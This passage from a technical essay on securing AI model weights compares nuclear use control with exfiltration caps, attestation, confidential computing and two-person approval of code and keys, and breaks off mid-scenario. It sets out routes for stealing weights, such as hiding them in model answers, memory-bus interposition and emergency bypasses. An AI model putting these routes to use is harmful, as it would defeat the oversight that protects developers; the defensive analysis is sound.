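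A cap is easier to set by working backwards from the highest chance of an unnoticed theft that the company will accept, say 10%. If the daily chance of detection is 1%, a theft must last ln(0.10) ÷ ln(0.99), or 229 days, for its chance of going unnoticed to fall to 10%. Spreading 125 gigabytes over that time gives a cap of about 50 kilobits a second. If the daily chance is really 0.1%, the theft must last 2,301 days, and the cap falls to 5 kilobits a second.

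Nobody knows the daily chance of detection accurately, so it may be better to leave it out of the calculation. The company can decide how long the model needs protection, for example the 12 months until rivals are likely to match it, and cap the outgoing data rate so that a theft would take that long. For 125 gigabytes, the cap is 32 kilobits a second. The theft would take 12 months even if the company never detected it.

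The factor of 16 is the least certain number in this calculation. It comes from a model several hundred times smaller than the one in the example, and a larger model might compress more or less. A company that allowed for a factor of 100 would need a cap of about 5 kilobits a second to keep the theft time at 12 months. The calculation should also start from the smallest model worth stealing. An enclave might also hold a model of 100 billion parameters, which takes up 200 gigabytes, or 12.5 gigabytes after compression by a factor of 16. At 50 kilobits a second, a thief could remove it in 23 days.

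Changing the weights themselves helps less. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made compressing it only 3–10% harder. They also studied a scheme that regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker could easily realign the pieces of a single layer, but recovering a whole model this way appeared much harder.

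A cap on outgoing data is useful largely because it gives people more time to stop a theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can intervene, thefts that last days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. With no cap, stealing the example model takes minutes or hours. A cap of 1 megabit a second stretches that to days. At 32 kilobits a second it takes about a year, so the company depends much less on having someone ready to disconnect the line.

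### Fitting legitimate traffic under the cap

Whether a company can live with such a low cap depends on what it sends out. Brown and colleagues estimate the daily data for a typical user of a chatbot, and their figures show how many users each cap could serve if it carried nothing else:

| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Users at 1 megabit a second | Users at 50 kilobits a second |
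|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 360,000 | 18,000 |
| The text and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 7,100 | 350 |
| The text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 30 megabytes | 360 | 18 |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 9 | 0 |

Text can be compressed much further because most of it is predictable. In the *Haiku to Opus* paper, Rinberg and colleagues use a small language model that both the sender and the receiver have. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sender transmits only enough bits to identify the actual one, about log₂(1/p) for a token with probability p. A token with a probability of one half takes about one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The receiver makes the same predictions and uses them to decode the bits into the exact text.

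In tests on real chatbot conversations, a general-purpose small model reduced the text to 18% of its size as uncompressed tokens, and small models adapted to particular topics reduced it to about 10%. The common compression program gzip reduced it to 77%. With tenfold compression, the company could serve 180,000 text users instead of 18,000 under a cap of 50 kilobits a second, or keep 18,000 users and lower the cap to 5 kilobits a second. The small model outside the enclave can be one that anyone may download, so it needs no protection.

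Greater savings require changing the answer that the user sees. Asking the large model to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems concisely roughly halved their compressed size again. The researchers also tried a protocol in which the small model drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes/no questions about it, so that only ten bits have to leave the enclave. On easier tests, this help let the small model solve 23% to 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved before, and on harder tests, 7% to 38%.

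These figures overstate how much knowledge the ten bits carried. On school mathematics problems, the small model recovered 23% with the large model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from checking its work. The researchers did not test open-ended writing, where answers are rarely just right or wrong. Their methods also need both sides to calculate identical results, and small numerical differences between machines can make a message unreadable.

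### What a cap costs

The SL5 draft's assumption does not hold for large public services. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users in their model of a GPT-4-like service. If each user received 10 pages of text a day, the total would be 3 terabytes, more than the size of the entire example model. Even compressed tenfold, the text would take up 300 gigabytes a day, enough to hold two compressed copies of the weights. A cap high enough to serve all those users would therefore be too high to make a theft slow.

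Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by banning publicly accessible systems from the SL5 network. They mainly consider a company that uses its models to automate its own AI research, and they expect this use to become more valuable than selling access. A company that also wants to sell access to the same model has to run it somewhere with a higher limit on outgoing data, and a thief would probably try to steal the weights from there.

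One defense is to check the content of outgoing traffic. A thief who can't open their own connection may hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and collect them through customer accounts. A 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues proposes a way to detect this. A model chooses each word using a stream of random numbers, so a separate trusted server can use the same stream to check whether the model would have chosen those words. An answer with hidden data contains words that the model probably would not have chosen. Small differences between machines cause some legitimate variation, and the thief can hide data only within that variation.

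On an open model of 30 billion parameters, the check cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen weights to less than 0.5% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of cases. For the service with 100 million users, 0.5% of the daily 3 terabytes is 15 gigabytes, so stealing the 125-gigabyte version would take about eight days instead of one hour. But the checking server needs its own readable copy of the weights, and the method doesn't detect a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. Anthropic reports in its roadmap that it has a working prototype of this kind of check on its production systems. It also began signing its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

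Images, voice and video are harder to fit under a cap, as the second table shows. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the main model from the systems that produce media. The protected model could send a short description across the boundary, and a less sensitive model outside could generate the image or speech. This doesn't work if the protected model generates the media itself.

A cap on outgoing data interferes most with training across several sites. The machines constantly exchange updates, and one full set of updates can be about as large as the model. Sending 2 terabytes at 1 megabit a second would take 185 days for a single exchange. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap may make such training infeasible. They offer the speculative alternative of having couriers carry updates between sites once a day, and they invite better ideas. They leave open whether encrypted long-distance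 links could ever be secure enough to replace the couriers.

### What passes under any cap

A cap on outbound data does little against distillation, in which customers train an imitation on a model's answers. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and noticeably improves the imitator at coding, cyber-attacks or biology. If a transcript averages 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total 1 gigabyte, which takes just over two hours to send at 1 megabit per second and under two days at 50 kilobits per second. The transcripts are also what the customer paid for, so blocking them would mean closing the service.

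The available defences make a model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows customers summaries of a model's reasoning, and uses a smaller model to shorten the text that its Fable 5 model writes between actions. To test these measures, it trained other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models gained clearly less at coding and cyber-attacks, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. Summaries are also shorter than the original reasoning, so they use less of a cap on outgoing data.

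Anthropic (2026) reported in September on misuse it had disrupted since December 2025. Only one case involved its most capable classes of model, and that case was illicit distillation. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that each defence against distillation makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Research methods can get past a limit on outgoing data even more easily. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines the techniques that developers use to build better models. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one of these techniques. A hundred lines of code come to about 5 kilobytes, which takes less than a second to send at 50 kilobits a second. A rival could use such a technique to train a strong model of its own.

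The researchers list 44 ways to attack these secrets. Their main answer is compartmentalisation, where few people know a complete method and each group knows only what it needs. At the highest levels of protection, a company might have to work in isolated buildings and restrict remote work, travel and communication. An outflow cap is designed for model weights, which are large, so a company that also wants to protect its methods needs a separate programme. Nuclear custodians protect warheads differently from warhead designs for a similar reason.

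### Signs that a cap is failing

Repeated temporary increases in the cap are the clearest warning sign. Each one may have a good reason, such as an urgent backup or a customer's deadline, but a thief needs little time at high speed. At 1 gigabit a second, 125 gigabytes can leave in 17 minutes, as much as a cap of 50 kilobits a second would allow in 231 days. The company should therefore record how many days of normal outflow each increase equals, so that whoever approves it can see how much data could leave. If the same team keeps asking for increases, its work probably belongs inside the enclave, or the company set the cap without understanding its traffic.

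A cap's effectiveness also depends on how much of it legitimate traffic uses. If legitimate traffic fills only a tenth of the cap, a thief can use the rest without slowing anyone down. If it constantly fills the whole cap, staff have a reason to send data through a connection the cap doesn't cover, such as a backup line, a maintenance connection or a monitoring system that sends its records elsewhere.

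Tests can reveal these routes. The US government control that the SL5 cap builds on also requires regular exfiltration tests, though it lets each organisation decide how often to run them. Security staff could try to send out a dummy file the size of the compressed model, using every connection they can find, and measure how much gets through in a day. With a cap of 50 kilobits a second, the total should be no more than 540 megabytes. If it is higher, the cap doesn't cover every route or someone has raised it.

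## Protecting weights while they are in use

An outflow cap slows a thief who can already read the weights. Use control, the measures that allow authorised use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay any other use, is meant to make a stolen weapon useless to the thief.

### How a nuclear weapon stays locked

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of an older safety manual, describes the main locks on nuclear weapons. The permissive action link, a coded lock inside the warhead, acts on the circuits that prepare the warhead for arming. Some weapons have similar locks outside the warhead. Crews need one kind of code to enable bombs and cruise missiles, and another to launch an intercontinental missile.

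Other measures are meant for cases where someone has reached the weapon. Command disablement lets custodians disable critical parts of the warhead. Active protection systems can detect tampering and disable the warhead by themselves. Units can also remove a critical component and lock it away separately until an order to use the weapon arrives.

A locked warhead should therefore not detonate if it is stolen. But the manual says only that the permissive action link delays an unauthorised detonation, and the thief still has the nuclear material. The Department of Energy counts the theft itself as "deliberate unauthorized use", even if nothing explodes.

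Its August order also requires staff to check that use-control features are in place and working at the earliest practicable point in a weapon's assembly, and that they stay in place until the latest practicable point in its dismantling. Unlocking a weapon for use is an exception that requires an order.

### Encryption locks a stored file

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, typically a random 256-bit number. A thief who tested a billion billion of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible keys every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years, on average, to find the right one. Encryption is stronger than a permissive action link, because a thief without the key gets nothing from the file, whereas a stolen weapon still contains nuclear material. Keeping the key in a separate system is like storing a weapon's critical component in another building.

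The key that decrypts the weights is an attractive target because it is only 32 bytes long. Under a cap of 50 kilobits a second, sending out the example fleet's compressed weights would take 231 days, but sending out the key would take five milliseconds. Someone who already has an encrypted copy, such as a backup or a courier's drive, needs only the key to read it. A company should therefore guard its encrypted copies too, and use a different key for each copy that leaves the enclave.

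If the company loses every copy of the key, it also loses the model, which breaks the "always" half of the always/never rule. The company therefore needs backups of the key, but a thief can steal those too.

### Why running a model removes the lock

To answer a request, a chip multiplies numbers derived from the request by the model's weights, and it needs the real weights to get the right result. Homomorphic encryption allows some calculations on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for serving a model of this size. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere inside the chip.

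The example fleet keeps 1,000 readable copies of the model on 16,000 accelerators around the clock. The equivalent for warheads would be to keep the whole stockpile unlocked and inspect the locks only on the spares. Each accelerator holds 125 gigabytes, one-sixteenth of the model, and 999 others hold the same piece. A thief needs all 16 pieces but can collect them from 16 different machines.

Weights in use are easier to protect than a warhead in one respect, because accelerator memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A thief who pulls a chip out of its rack gets the hardware but not the model. The danger is that someone reads the memory, or the data on its way there, while the machine is running.

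### One load, step by step

On machines without special protection, a load goes as follows:

1. **Encrypted file.** Storage sends the 2-terabyte file over the network to host machines, the computers that control groups of accelerators. Storage administrators and anyone tapping the network see only scrambled data.
2. **Key release.** A host asks the key management system for the key. The system checks the host's credentials and sends it. Administrators of the key system may be able to read the key, and so can anyone who has stolen the host's credentials.
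3. **Host machine.** The host decrypts the weights in its main memory. Its administrators and its operating system can read them there, and so can the software that divides the machine among several users.
4. **Connection to the accelerators.** The host sends each accelerator its 125 gigabytes. Anyone who has attached a recording device to the connection can read them.
5. **Accelerator memory.** The weights stay here until the next reload, about 12 hours later. Software on the host can normally read this memory, as can any program running on the accelerator with enough privileges.
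6. **Links between chips.** The 16 accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results, and some loading software also passes weights from chip to chip. Someone with access to the links or their switches could record this traffic.

Besides its main processor, a server has a small management computer that technicians use for remote repairs. The NVIDIA paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) warns that this computer gives technicians full access to everything in the machine. Hopper and Blackwell are two generations of NVIDIA accelerators.

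The Department of Energy's timing rule suggests a standard for loading weights, which is to keep them encrypted until the latest practicable point. On an ordinary machine they become readable at step 3, long before the accelerator needs them.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data from the rest of the machine during processing. Some Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine, a software-based computer whose memory the owner of the physical machine can't read. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators can connect to such a virtual machine and extend this protection to their own memory.

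Attestation is cryptographic proof, given by a chip, of which hardware and software it is running. A company can combine it with confidential computing so that the key goes only to an approved chip running approved code:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each accelerator. When the accelerator starts, it accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) that NVIDIA has signed, and it records fingerprints of what it has loaded.
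2. The confidential virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a temporary key, which they use to encrypt everything that passes between them.
3. The key management system sends them a fresh random number. The processor and the accelerator return signed reports that include this number, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The key management system checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved versions.
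5. If everything matches, it encrypts the weight key so that only that virtual machine can open it, and sends it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and encrypts them again with the temporary key. The accelerator then copies them into its own memory and decrypts them.

This stops most of those who could read the weights at steps 3 to 5 of the ordinary load. The host's administrators get only encrypted data, and so does any device recording traffic between the host and the accelerator. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that confidential mode blocks the management computer from accessing customers' data. It also switches off a common debugging port and the performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing.

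Encryption at this stage also detects interference. Each message carries a tag calculated from its contents and the shared key, so the receiver rejects a message that someone has altered. Both sides also count messages, so the receiver rejects a valid message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from the software inside the protected area, because the program that serves the model has to use them. An attacker who finds a flaw in that program may be able to read the weights without touching the hardware. Attestation proves which version of the program is running but not that the version is safe, so the list of approved versions matters as much as the chip. No single person should be able to change that list.

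The company also has to trust the manufacturers. As *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains, the method extends the boundary of trust from the processor to the accelerator, so a serious flaw in either can defeat it. Outsiders have trouble checking for such flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an academic review, describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The review also tests whether data stays protected between processor and accelerator, and its security findings were reported to NVIDIA.

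Attestation is also a looser control than a permissive action link because it checks whether the machine is the right one, but not whether anybody should be loading the model. A weapon's code arrives because people with authority have decided to use that weapon, whereas software in the example fleet releases keys for 2,000 loads a day.

Withholding keys does only part of what command disablement does for a nuclear weapon. If the company stops releasing keys, no new copy of the model can start, but copies already running do not stop immediately. If they were loaded at evenly spaced times, half the fleet would still be serving after six hours, and the last copy would stop after 12. To shut everything down at once, the company has to reset the accelerators, which also destroys the temporary keys.

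### Gaps in commercial accelerators

The SL5 draft requires more than these products offer. Thiergart and colleagues want weights to arrive at the accelerator still encrypted with the original key and become readable only there. The accelerator would control which parts of its memory the host could reach, and not even an administrator could override this. On Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification both depend on the host processor's protection, and the weights are readable in the host processor's protected memory before they reach the accelerator.

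Physical attack is the second gap. The draft calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's computing cores and its memory, since both hold readable data. This might include wiping the data when the chip detects an intrusion, much as active protection disables a warhead. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. In NVIDIA's own description, though, Nertney and Mandakolathur put only "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope. They put "basic" ones in scope, including recording devices on the memory connections, but leave the protection of the host's memory to the processor makers, who don't promise to stop such devices.

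In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that this could also defeat the NVIDIA attestation that relies on them. Intel kept such attacks out of scope in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also considered them out of scope and said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it therefore planned no mitigations.

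These answers are reasonable for the processors' usual customers, who mainly worry about a cloud provider's software or other tenants. They are much less reassuring for a company whose adversary might bribe a technician. That company can trust the attestation report only if nobody has tampered with the machine that produced it, and it needs guards and locks to ensure that.

The third gap is that an attacker who controls the host might run operations in an order that copies the weights out, even if every small operation on the accelerator is approved. The draft suggests two possible solutions. Firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the host processor. Or engineers could fuse the operations into a few large programs and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. A company could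 take the second approach without the chip maker's help, but it would make the company's software more complicated.

### What the 2026 hardware changes

NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, combines Rubin accelerators with NVIDIA's own Vera processor. NVIDIA launched it in January and promised that partners would offer it in the second half of the year (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* has since reported that the platform is in production and that cloud providers including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

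Protection for the links between chips has improved most. On Hopper, eight accelerators can work inside one confidential virtual machine, but traffic between them is unencrypted. NVIDIA says it removed the encryption in this mode to improve performance. Blackwell encrypts the links but still limits a confidential virtual machine to eight accelerators. A running copy in the example fleet needs 16, so it would span two machines, and the company would have to protect the traffic between them separately. On Vera Rubin, the protected area can cover a rack of 72 accelerators. NVIDIA says each has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so one rack could hold about ten copies of the example model's 2 terabytes of weights, or six running copies if each also kept the working memory it has in the example fleet.

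| What the SL5 draft asks for | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator keeps the host out of its memory without help from the host's processor | No | No | Apparently not, since the Vera processor is part of the protected area |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Not in the eight-accelerator mode | Yes, for up to eight | Yes, across a rack, according to NVIDIA |
| Protection from determined physical attack | No | No | Unconfirmed |
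| Protection from harmful sequences of approved operations | No | No | Unconfirmed |

The new platform therefore clearly closes one gap. It also leaves fewer manufacturers to trust, because NVIDIA now makes both the host processor, Vera, and the accelerator, but the processor still has to be trustworthy. NVIDIA describes Vera as supporting trusted environments on a single processor or across a rack. The 2025 demonstrations involved Intel and AMD processors, so they don't prove that Vera has the same weakness. Buyers should ask NVIDIA to state in writing which physical attacks the platform withstands, and assume that it withstands only basic ones until they have an answer.

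Slowdown is a weaker reason than it once was to leave protection switched off. NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown when serving the open model Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell in confidential mode, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-native speed on Vera Rubin. Both claims come from the seller. The example fleet would need about 160 more accelerators to make up for each 1% of slowdown. NVIDIA's operations guide also lists smaller drawbacks: some programming features don't work in confidential mode, and with some versions of the virtualisation software, a host needs twice as much memory as it assigns to virtual machines.

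The SL5 draft leaves open whether better accelerators will arrive in time. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to demand them while manufacturers are still designing the chips. A company that needs protection now has to compensate in other ways.

### Fewer sites

Keeping the model at fewer sites leaves fewer places where someone could tamper with a machine. The SL5 draft requires two vetted people in the secure area at all times. If that means around the clock, each site needs 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. Ten sites would need the equivalent of 84 full-time jobs, and two sites about 17. Fewer buildings also cost less to equip with shielding, guards and alarms.

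Keeping the weights at fewer sites makes the service less resilient. If 1,000 copies were split evenly between two sites, a power failure at one would halve the service's capacity, whereas with ten sites it would remove a tenth. Distant customers would also wait longer for answers, and each site would need a much larger power supply. The arrangement has begun to fail when copies appear at an unapproved site, most likely a data centre rented temporarily to meet high demand.

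### Shielded racks and tamper protection

Thiergart and colleagues also want shielded enclosures around the racks that process the most sensitive models. These block the radio signals that electronics emit, which an eavesdropper might use to reconstruct data. A locked enclosure also delays anyone who wants to attach a device. The draft leaves open whether racks need the US National Security Agency's full shielding specification or a reduced one.

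Secure facilities allow guards 15 minutes to respond to an alarm when secrets are in approved safes, and five minutes when they are in the open. A company can't lock a running accelerator in a safe, so the five-minute limit is the more suitable target.

Shielding slows maintenance. If one accelerator in 1,000 needed hands-on attention each day, staff in the example fleet would open an enclosure 16 times a day, and each opening would give somebody physical access. Hardware that is quicker to repair helps, and NVIDIA says the modular trays in Vera Rubin make servicing up to 18 times faster. With automatic wiping, a false alarm on one accelerator would stop a whole running copy of the model until it reloaded.

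Early signs of failure include a door opening without a matching repair job and a tray going back into service after repair without an inspection.

### Keys bound to particular hardware

The company can restrict keys to accelerators in its own inventory, so that a genuine NVIDIA chip in somebody else's building fails the check. To do this, it has to record the identity of all 16,000 accelerators when they arrive and update the record whenever staff replace one. Every firmware update changes the fingerprints. If engineers install an update before the approved list includes it, the affected machines can't load the model.

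This means the lock can interrupt the service. At 2,000 loads a day, a one-hour failure of the key management system blocks about 83 loads, and a six-hour failure blocks 500. The Department of Energy's order requires officials to evaluate whether a control that supports one part of surety harms another, and to document the trade-offs. An AI company should do the same before an outage, because engineers trying to restore a failing service will look for a way around the lock.

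The usual shortcuts are saving a key on the hosts so that they can restart without requesting it, and adding a setting that releases keys when attestation is unavailable. Either one reduces the protection to that of ordinary encryption, and anyone who controls the host can read the weights. Old firmware that stays on the approved list for months is a less obvious warning sign, because attackers may already know its flaws.

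### Withholding a model from outside customers

A company can avoid some of these risks by not letting other organisations host the weights. Confidential computing is attractive for such hosting because it is meant to let a customer run the model without being able to read it. But the customer owns the building, employs the technicians and can keep the machine indefinitely, and the manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks by the machine's owner. The same concern applies to rented cloud servers, though a large provider has more to lose from being caught.

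A company that keeps its weights in-house loses sales to customers who insist on running the model themselves, such as governments and banks with strict data rules. It might offer them a weaker model whose theft it could tolerate. It could also keep its strongest model from all outside users, as the SL5 network's ban on public systems would require, but it would then have to earn its return on that model entirely from internal use. The policy erodes if staff grant exceptions one customer at a time, or if a "weaker" model improves so much that it needs the same protection as the strongest one.

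### Machines that serve without valid attestation

Whatever combination a company chooses, it should be able to list every accelerator serving the model and show a recent, valid attestation report for each. A machine that serves the model without one either got the weights by bypassing the lock or has changed since it passed attestation. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification, with logs that reveal any later alteration.

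Checking only at loading time leaves a gap of about 12 hours in the example fleet. Hourly checks would produce 384,000 reports a day. If 0.1% of them failed for harmless reasons, staff would get 384 alerts a day, so the system should retry automatically and alert people only when an accelerator fails repeatedly. The company also has to decide beforehand whether to stop the affected copy or leave it running while someone investigates, which gives an attacker more time. Stopping it protects the weights, and a fleet with some spare copies can do without it.

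A valid attestation report can still reveal a security problem. NVIDIA's accelerators have a developer mode that keeps encryption on but re-enables the performance counters, and the report shows when this mode is active. An accelerator in that mode should never hold the real weights. It is worse if two machines report the same identity, because each accelerator's identity key should exist in only one place, and a duplicate suggests that someone has extracted it.

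## Applying the two-person rule to automated handling

Attestation does not establish whether anyone intended a machine to have the weights. For nuclear weapons, the two-person rule provides much of the assurance that access is intended, but the rule is hard to apply when software does nearly all the handling.

### What the rule asks of the second person

The Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) require at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon. Both must be able to "detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task and must understand the applicable safety and security requirements. The rules for a particular weapon system can make exceptions. The 2014 manual that now applies may word the rule differently.

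The second person's ability to recognise a wrong step matters as much as their presence. Someone who can't tell maintenance from sabotage could watch a technician without protecting the weapon. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, quotes the Air Force's aim of stopping a lone individual from carrying out an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure. Some equipment also enforces the rule. A Titan II missile would launch only if the crew turned two keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

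Other rules make the second person's job possible. Crews may use only certified procedures, so an observer knows what the next step should be. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction also bars people with Sigma 14 access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is a category of secrets that includes ways to bypass a weapon's protections and detonate it. An AI company could similarly bar engineers who know of unrepaired flaws in its approval system from serving as approvers.

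The two-person rule works only if the second person can see the act and has time to stop it, as when a technician opens a warhead's casing. When a program reads a file at 3 a.m., seconds after another program read it, the act is out of view and too fast to interrupt.

### Approving every load

Applied literally to weights, the two-person rule would require two people to approve each load. In the example fleet, with 2,000 loads a day and each approver spending five minutes per load, approvals would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. Since requests arrive around the clock, about 14 people would be approving loads at any moment, and covering the whole week would take 58 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness.

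The approval work would also come in bursts. If an urgent repair required restarting all 1,000 copies, seven pairs of approvers would need about 12 hours to approve them all.

At ten seconds per approver the total falls to 11 hours a day, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the request. Even five minutes wouldn't help much, because a request contains little more than a machine, a job number, the name of a model and a time. A load through a hijacked job looks legitimate, as it does in the storage logs, and copying from a machine already serving the model produces no request. The approvers would be present, as the rule requires, but they wouldn't be able to recognise a wrong step, which it also requires.

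Hiring so many approvers also creates more possible insiders. If each had a 1% chance of working for a thief, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that at least two did would be 11% in a group of 58 and 0.3% in a group of eight. Two corrupt approvers would still have to receive the same request. The standards agency NIST, whose control catalogue Thiergart and colleagues build on, suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder, which is easier than finding 58 trustworthy people.

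### Weight transfers that run unattended

A scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, starts most loads without anyone deciding on each one. Engineers tell it how many copies of the model to run, and it continually checks that this many are running. When a machine fails, the scheduler starts a new copy on a healthy one, and that copy fetches the weights. When customers send more requests, another program raises the target number and the scheduler starts more copies.

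Reinforcement learning can move weights far more often. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The copies of the model that make the attempts often run on different accelerators from those used for training, so they need the updated weights after each adjustment.

Developers compete to make these transfers fast. In the notes to its checkpoint-engine software (2025), Moonshot reports updating its Kimi K2 model across thousands of accelerators in about 20 seconds. In *RDMA Point-to-Point Communication for LLM Systems*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) report 1.3 seconds for trillion-parameter models, the same size as Kimi K2 and the example model. Both figures come from the systems' developers.

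Suppose a training run sends new weights to 50 copies of the model every ten minutes, or 7,200 loads a day. If two people each spent five minutes approving every load, the approvals would take 1,200 staff hours a day. Pausing training for five minutes at each of the 144 daily updates would add up to 12 hours a day, while the transfers would take 48 minutes at Moonshot's speed. A company that imposed this rule would probably exempt reinforcement learning within a week, and each exempt transfer would carry a complete, recent copy of the model.

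### Moving the second person to the controls

Programs follow instructions that people wrote, approved or installed. If two people control those instructions, machines can load weights without further approval. Nuclear units do something similar when they certify procedures and software before an operation.

Thiergart and colleagues call the two-person rule dual authorisation. They let each company decide which commands need it, but emphasise operations that involve protected models or their keys. At least one of the two people must be a weight custodian, someone at the highest of the draft's five levels of staff vetting. Software or cryptography must enforce the rule, so that a written policy is never the only thing stopping one person from acting alone.

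The draft adds two restrictions on what can run inside a weight enclave. Under allow-by-exception execution, machines run only programs on an approved list, so engineers can't open an interactive session there and try out commands. Under code signing, someone with the company's private signing key produces a signature from a program's hash after testing, and accelerators check the signature before they run the program. The check applies even to the small operations that make up a calculation. Like attestation, a signature identifies a version of a program but doesn't show that it is safe.

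| What governs the machines | What one person could do alone | Where two people act | How the control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Add a line that copies decrypted weights to a disk | Review and signing of every version | Reviewers approve the source, but a tampered build machine produces a different program |
| Configuration | Turn on crash reports that save the contents of memory, or send backups to a new address | The same review as code | Staff regard settings as harmless and exempt them |
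| Keys | Export the weight key, or add a machine to the approved list | Two shares of a split key, or two approvals inside protected hardware | One person ends up holding both shares |
| Exceptions | Skip a check until a problem is fixed | Two approvals and an automatic expiry | Staff renew the exception until it is permanent |

Having two people review each change to the systems that handle weights takes far less work than having them approve each load. If engineers release ten changes a day and two people spend half an hour on each, the reviews take ten person-hours a day instead of 333. The reviewers also have a specific change to examine.

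However, each approval now covers much more. A nuclear pair's mistake affects the weapon in front of them, while a bad software release affects 2,000 loads a day until somebody notices. Software companies often limit such mistakes by releasing to a few machines first and watching for trouble. This helps with crashes but does little against theft, because a single running copy contains the whole model.

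### Splitting a key between people

Split knowledge means that no one person knows a whole key. A widely used method from the cryptographer Adi Shamir can let any two of five custodians rebuild a key K. A program picks a random number a and calculates f(x) = K + ax. The first custodian gets f(1), the second f(2), and so on.

With K = 7 and a = 3, the first two shares are 10 and 13, and 2 × 10 − 13 = 7 recovers the key. Someone who has only the first share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some value of a. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so not even the key's approximate size can be inferred from one share. With five shares, the company can lose three and still recover the key.

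Custodians can't do this 2,000 times a day. Instead, they would use their shares to unlock a master key when they start the key management system or change its approved list. The system would then automatically release working keys to machines that pass attestation.

The key shares are most exposed when they are combined. If the custodians type them into an ordinary laptop, whoever controls the laptop gets the whole key, so the custodians should combine them only inside tamper-resistant hardware. The two-person rule also fails if a custodian goes on holiday and leaves a share with a colleague who already has one, and the system would show no sign of it. A company can reduce the temptation to do this by naming enough custodians to cover absences.

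### One code change from author to fleet

Suppose an engineer named Ana wants to shorten the time a copy of the model takes to restart. She writes a change that keeps the weights on each host machine's disk, so that a restarting copy doesn't have to fetch them over the network.

1. **Proposal.** Ana submits the change. The release system records a hash of its exact text and runs tests with a dummy model, which all pass.
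2. **Review.** Ben, another engineer, and Carla, a weight custodian, read the change separately. Ben approves it. Carla asks what form the saved file takes, finds that the program saves it after decryption, and rejects the change.
3. **Correction.** Ana rewrites the program so that it saves the encrypted file. The hash is now different, so Ben's approval no longer counts and both of them review the change again.
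4. **Build.** Two separate machines turn the approved text into a program. If the results differ, the release stops, because one of the machines may have added something.
5. **Signing.** The signing service confirms that both approvals match the hash, then signs the program. Neither Ana nor the service's administrator can make it sign without them.
6. **Listing.** Two people add the new version's fingerprint to the key management system's approved list and set a date for removing the old one.
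7. **Deployment.** Copies pick up the new version as they reload. Within about 12 hours the whole fleet is running it, and nobody has approved any of the loads.

Ana had no bad intentions, and her first version passed the tests because it worked. The process depended on Carla knowing that decrypted weights should never reach a disk. A reviewer who only checked that the code ran properly would have been present but unable to detect the error.

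Programs also contain libraries that outsiders wrote. If the release system fetches the latest version of a library at step 4, it adds code that Ben and Carla never saw. A library update must therefore go through the same steps as Ana's change, which many engineers will find tedious.

### One emergency override

Suppose a faulty update to the approved list at 3 a.m. makes the key management system reject healthy machines. Every reload fails, and the fleet loses about 83 copies an hour. The engineer on call wants to turn off the check.

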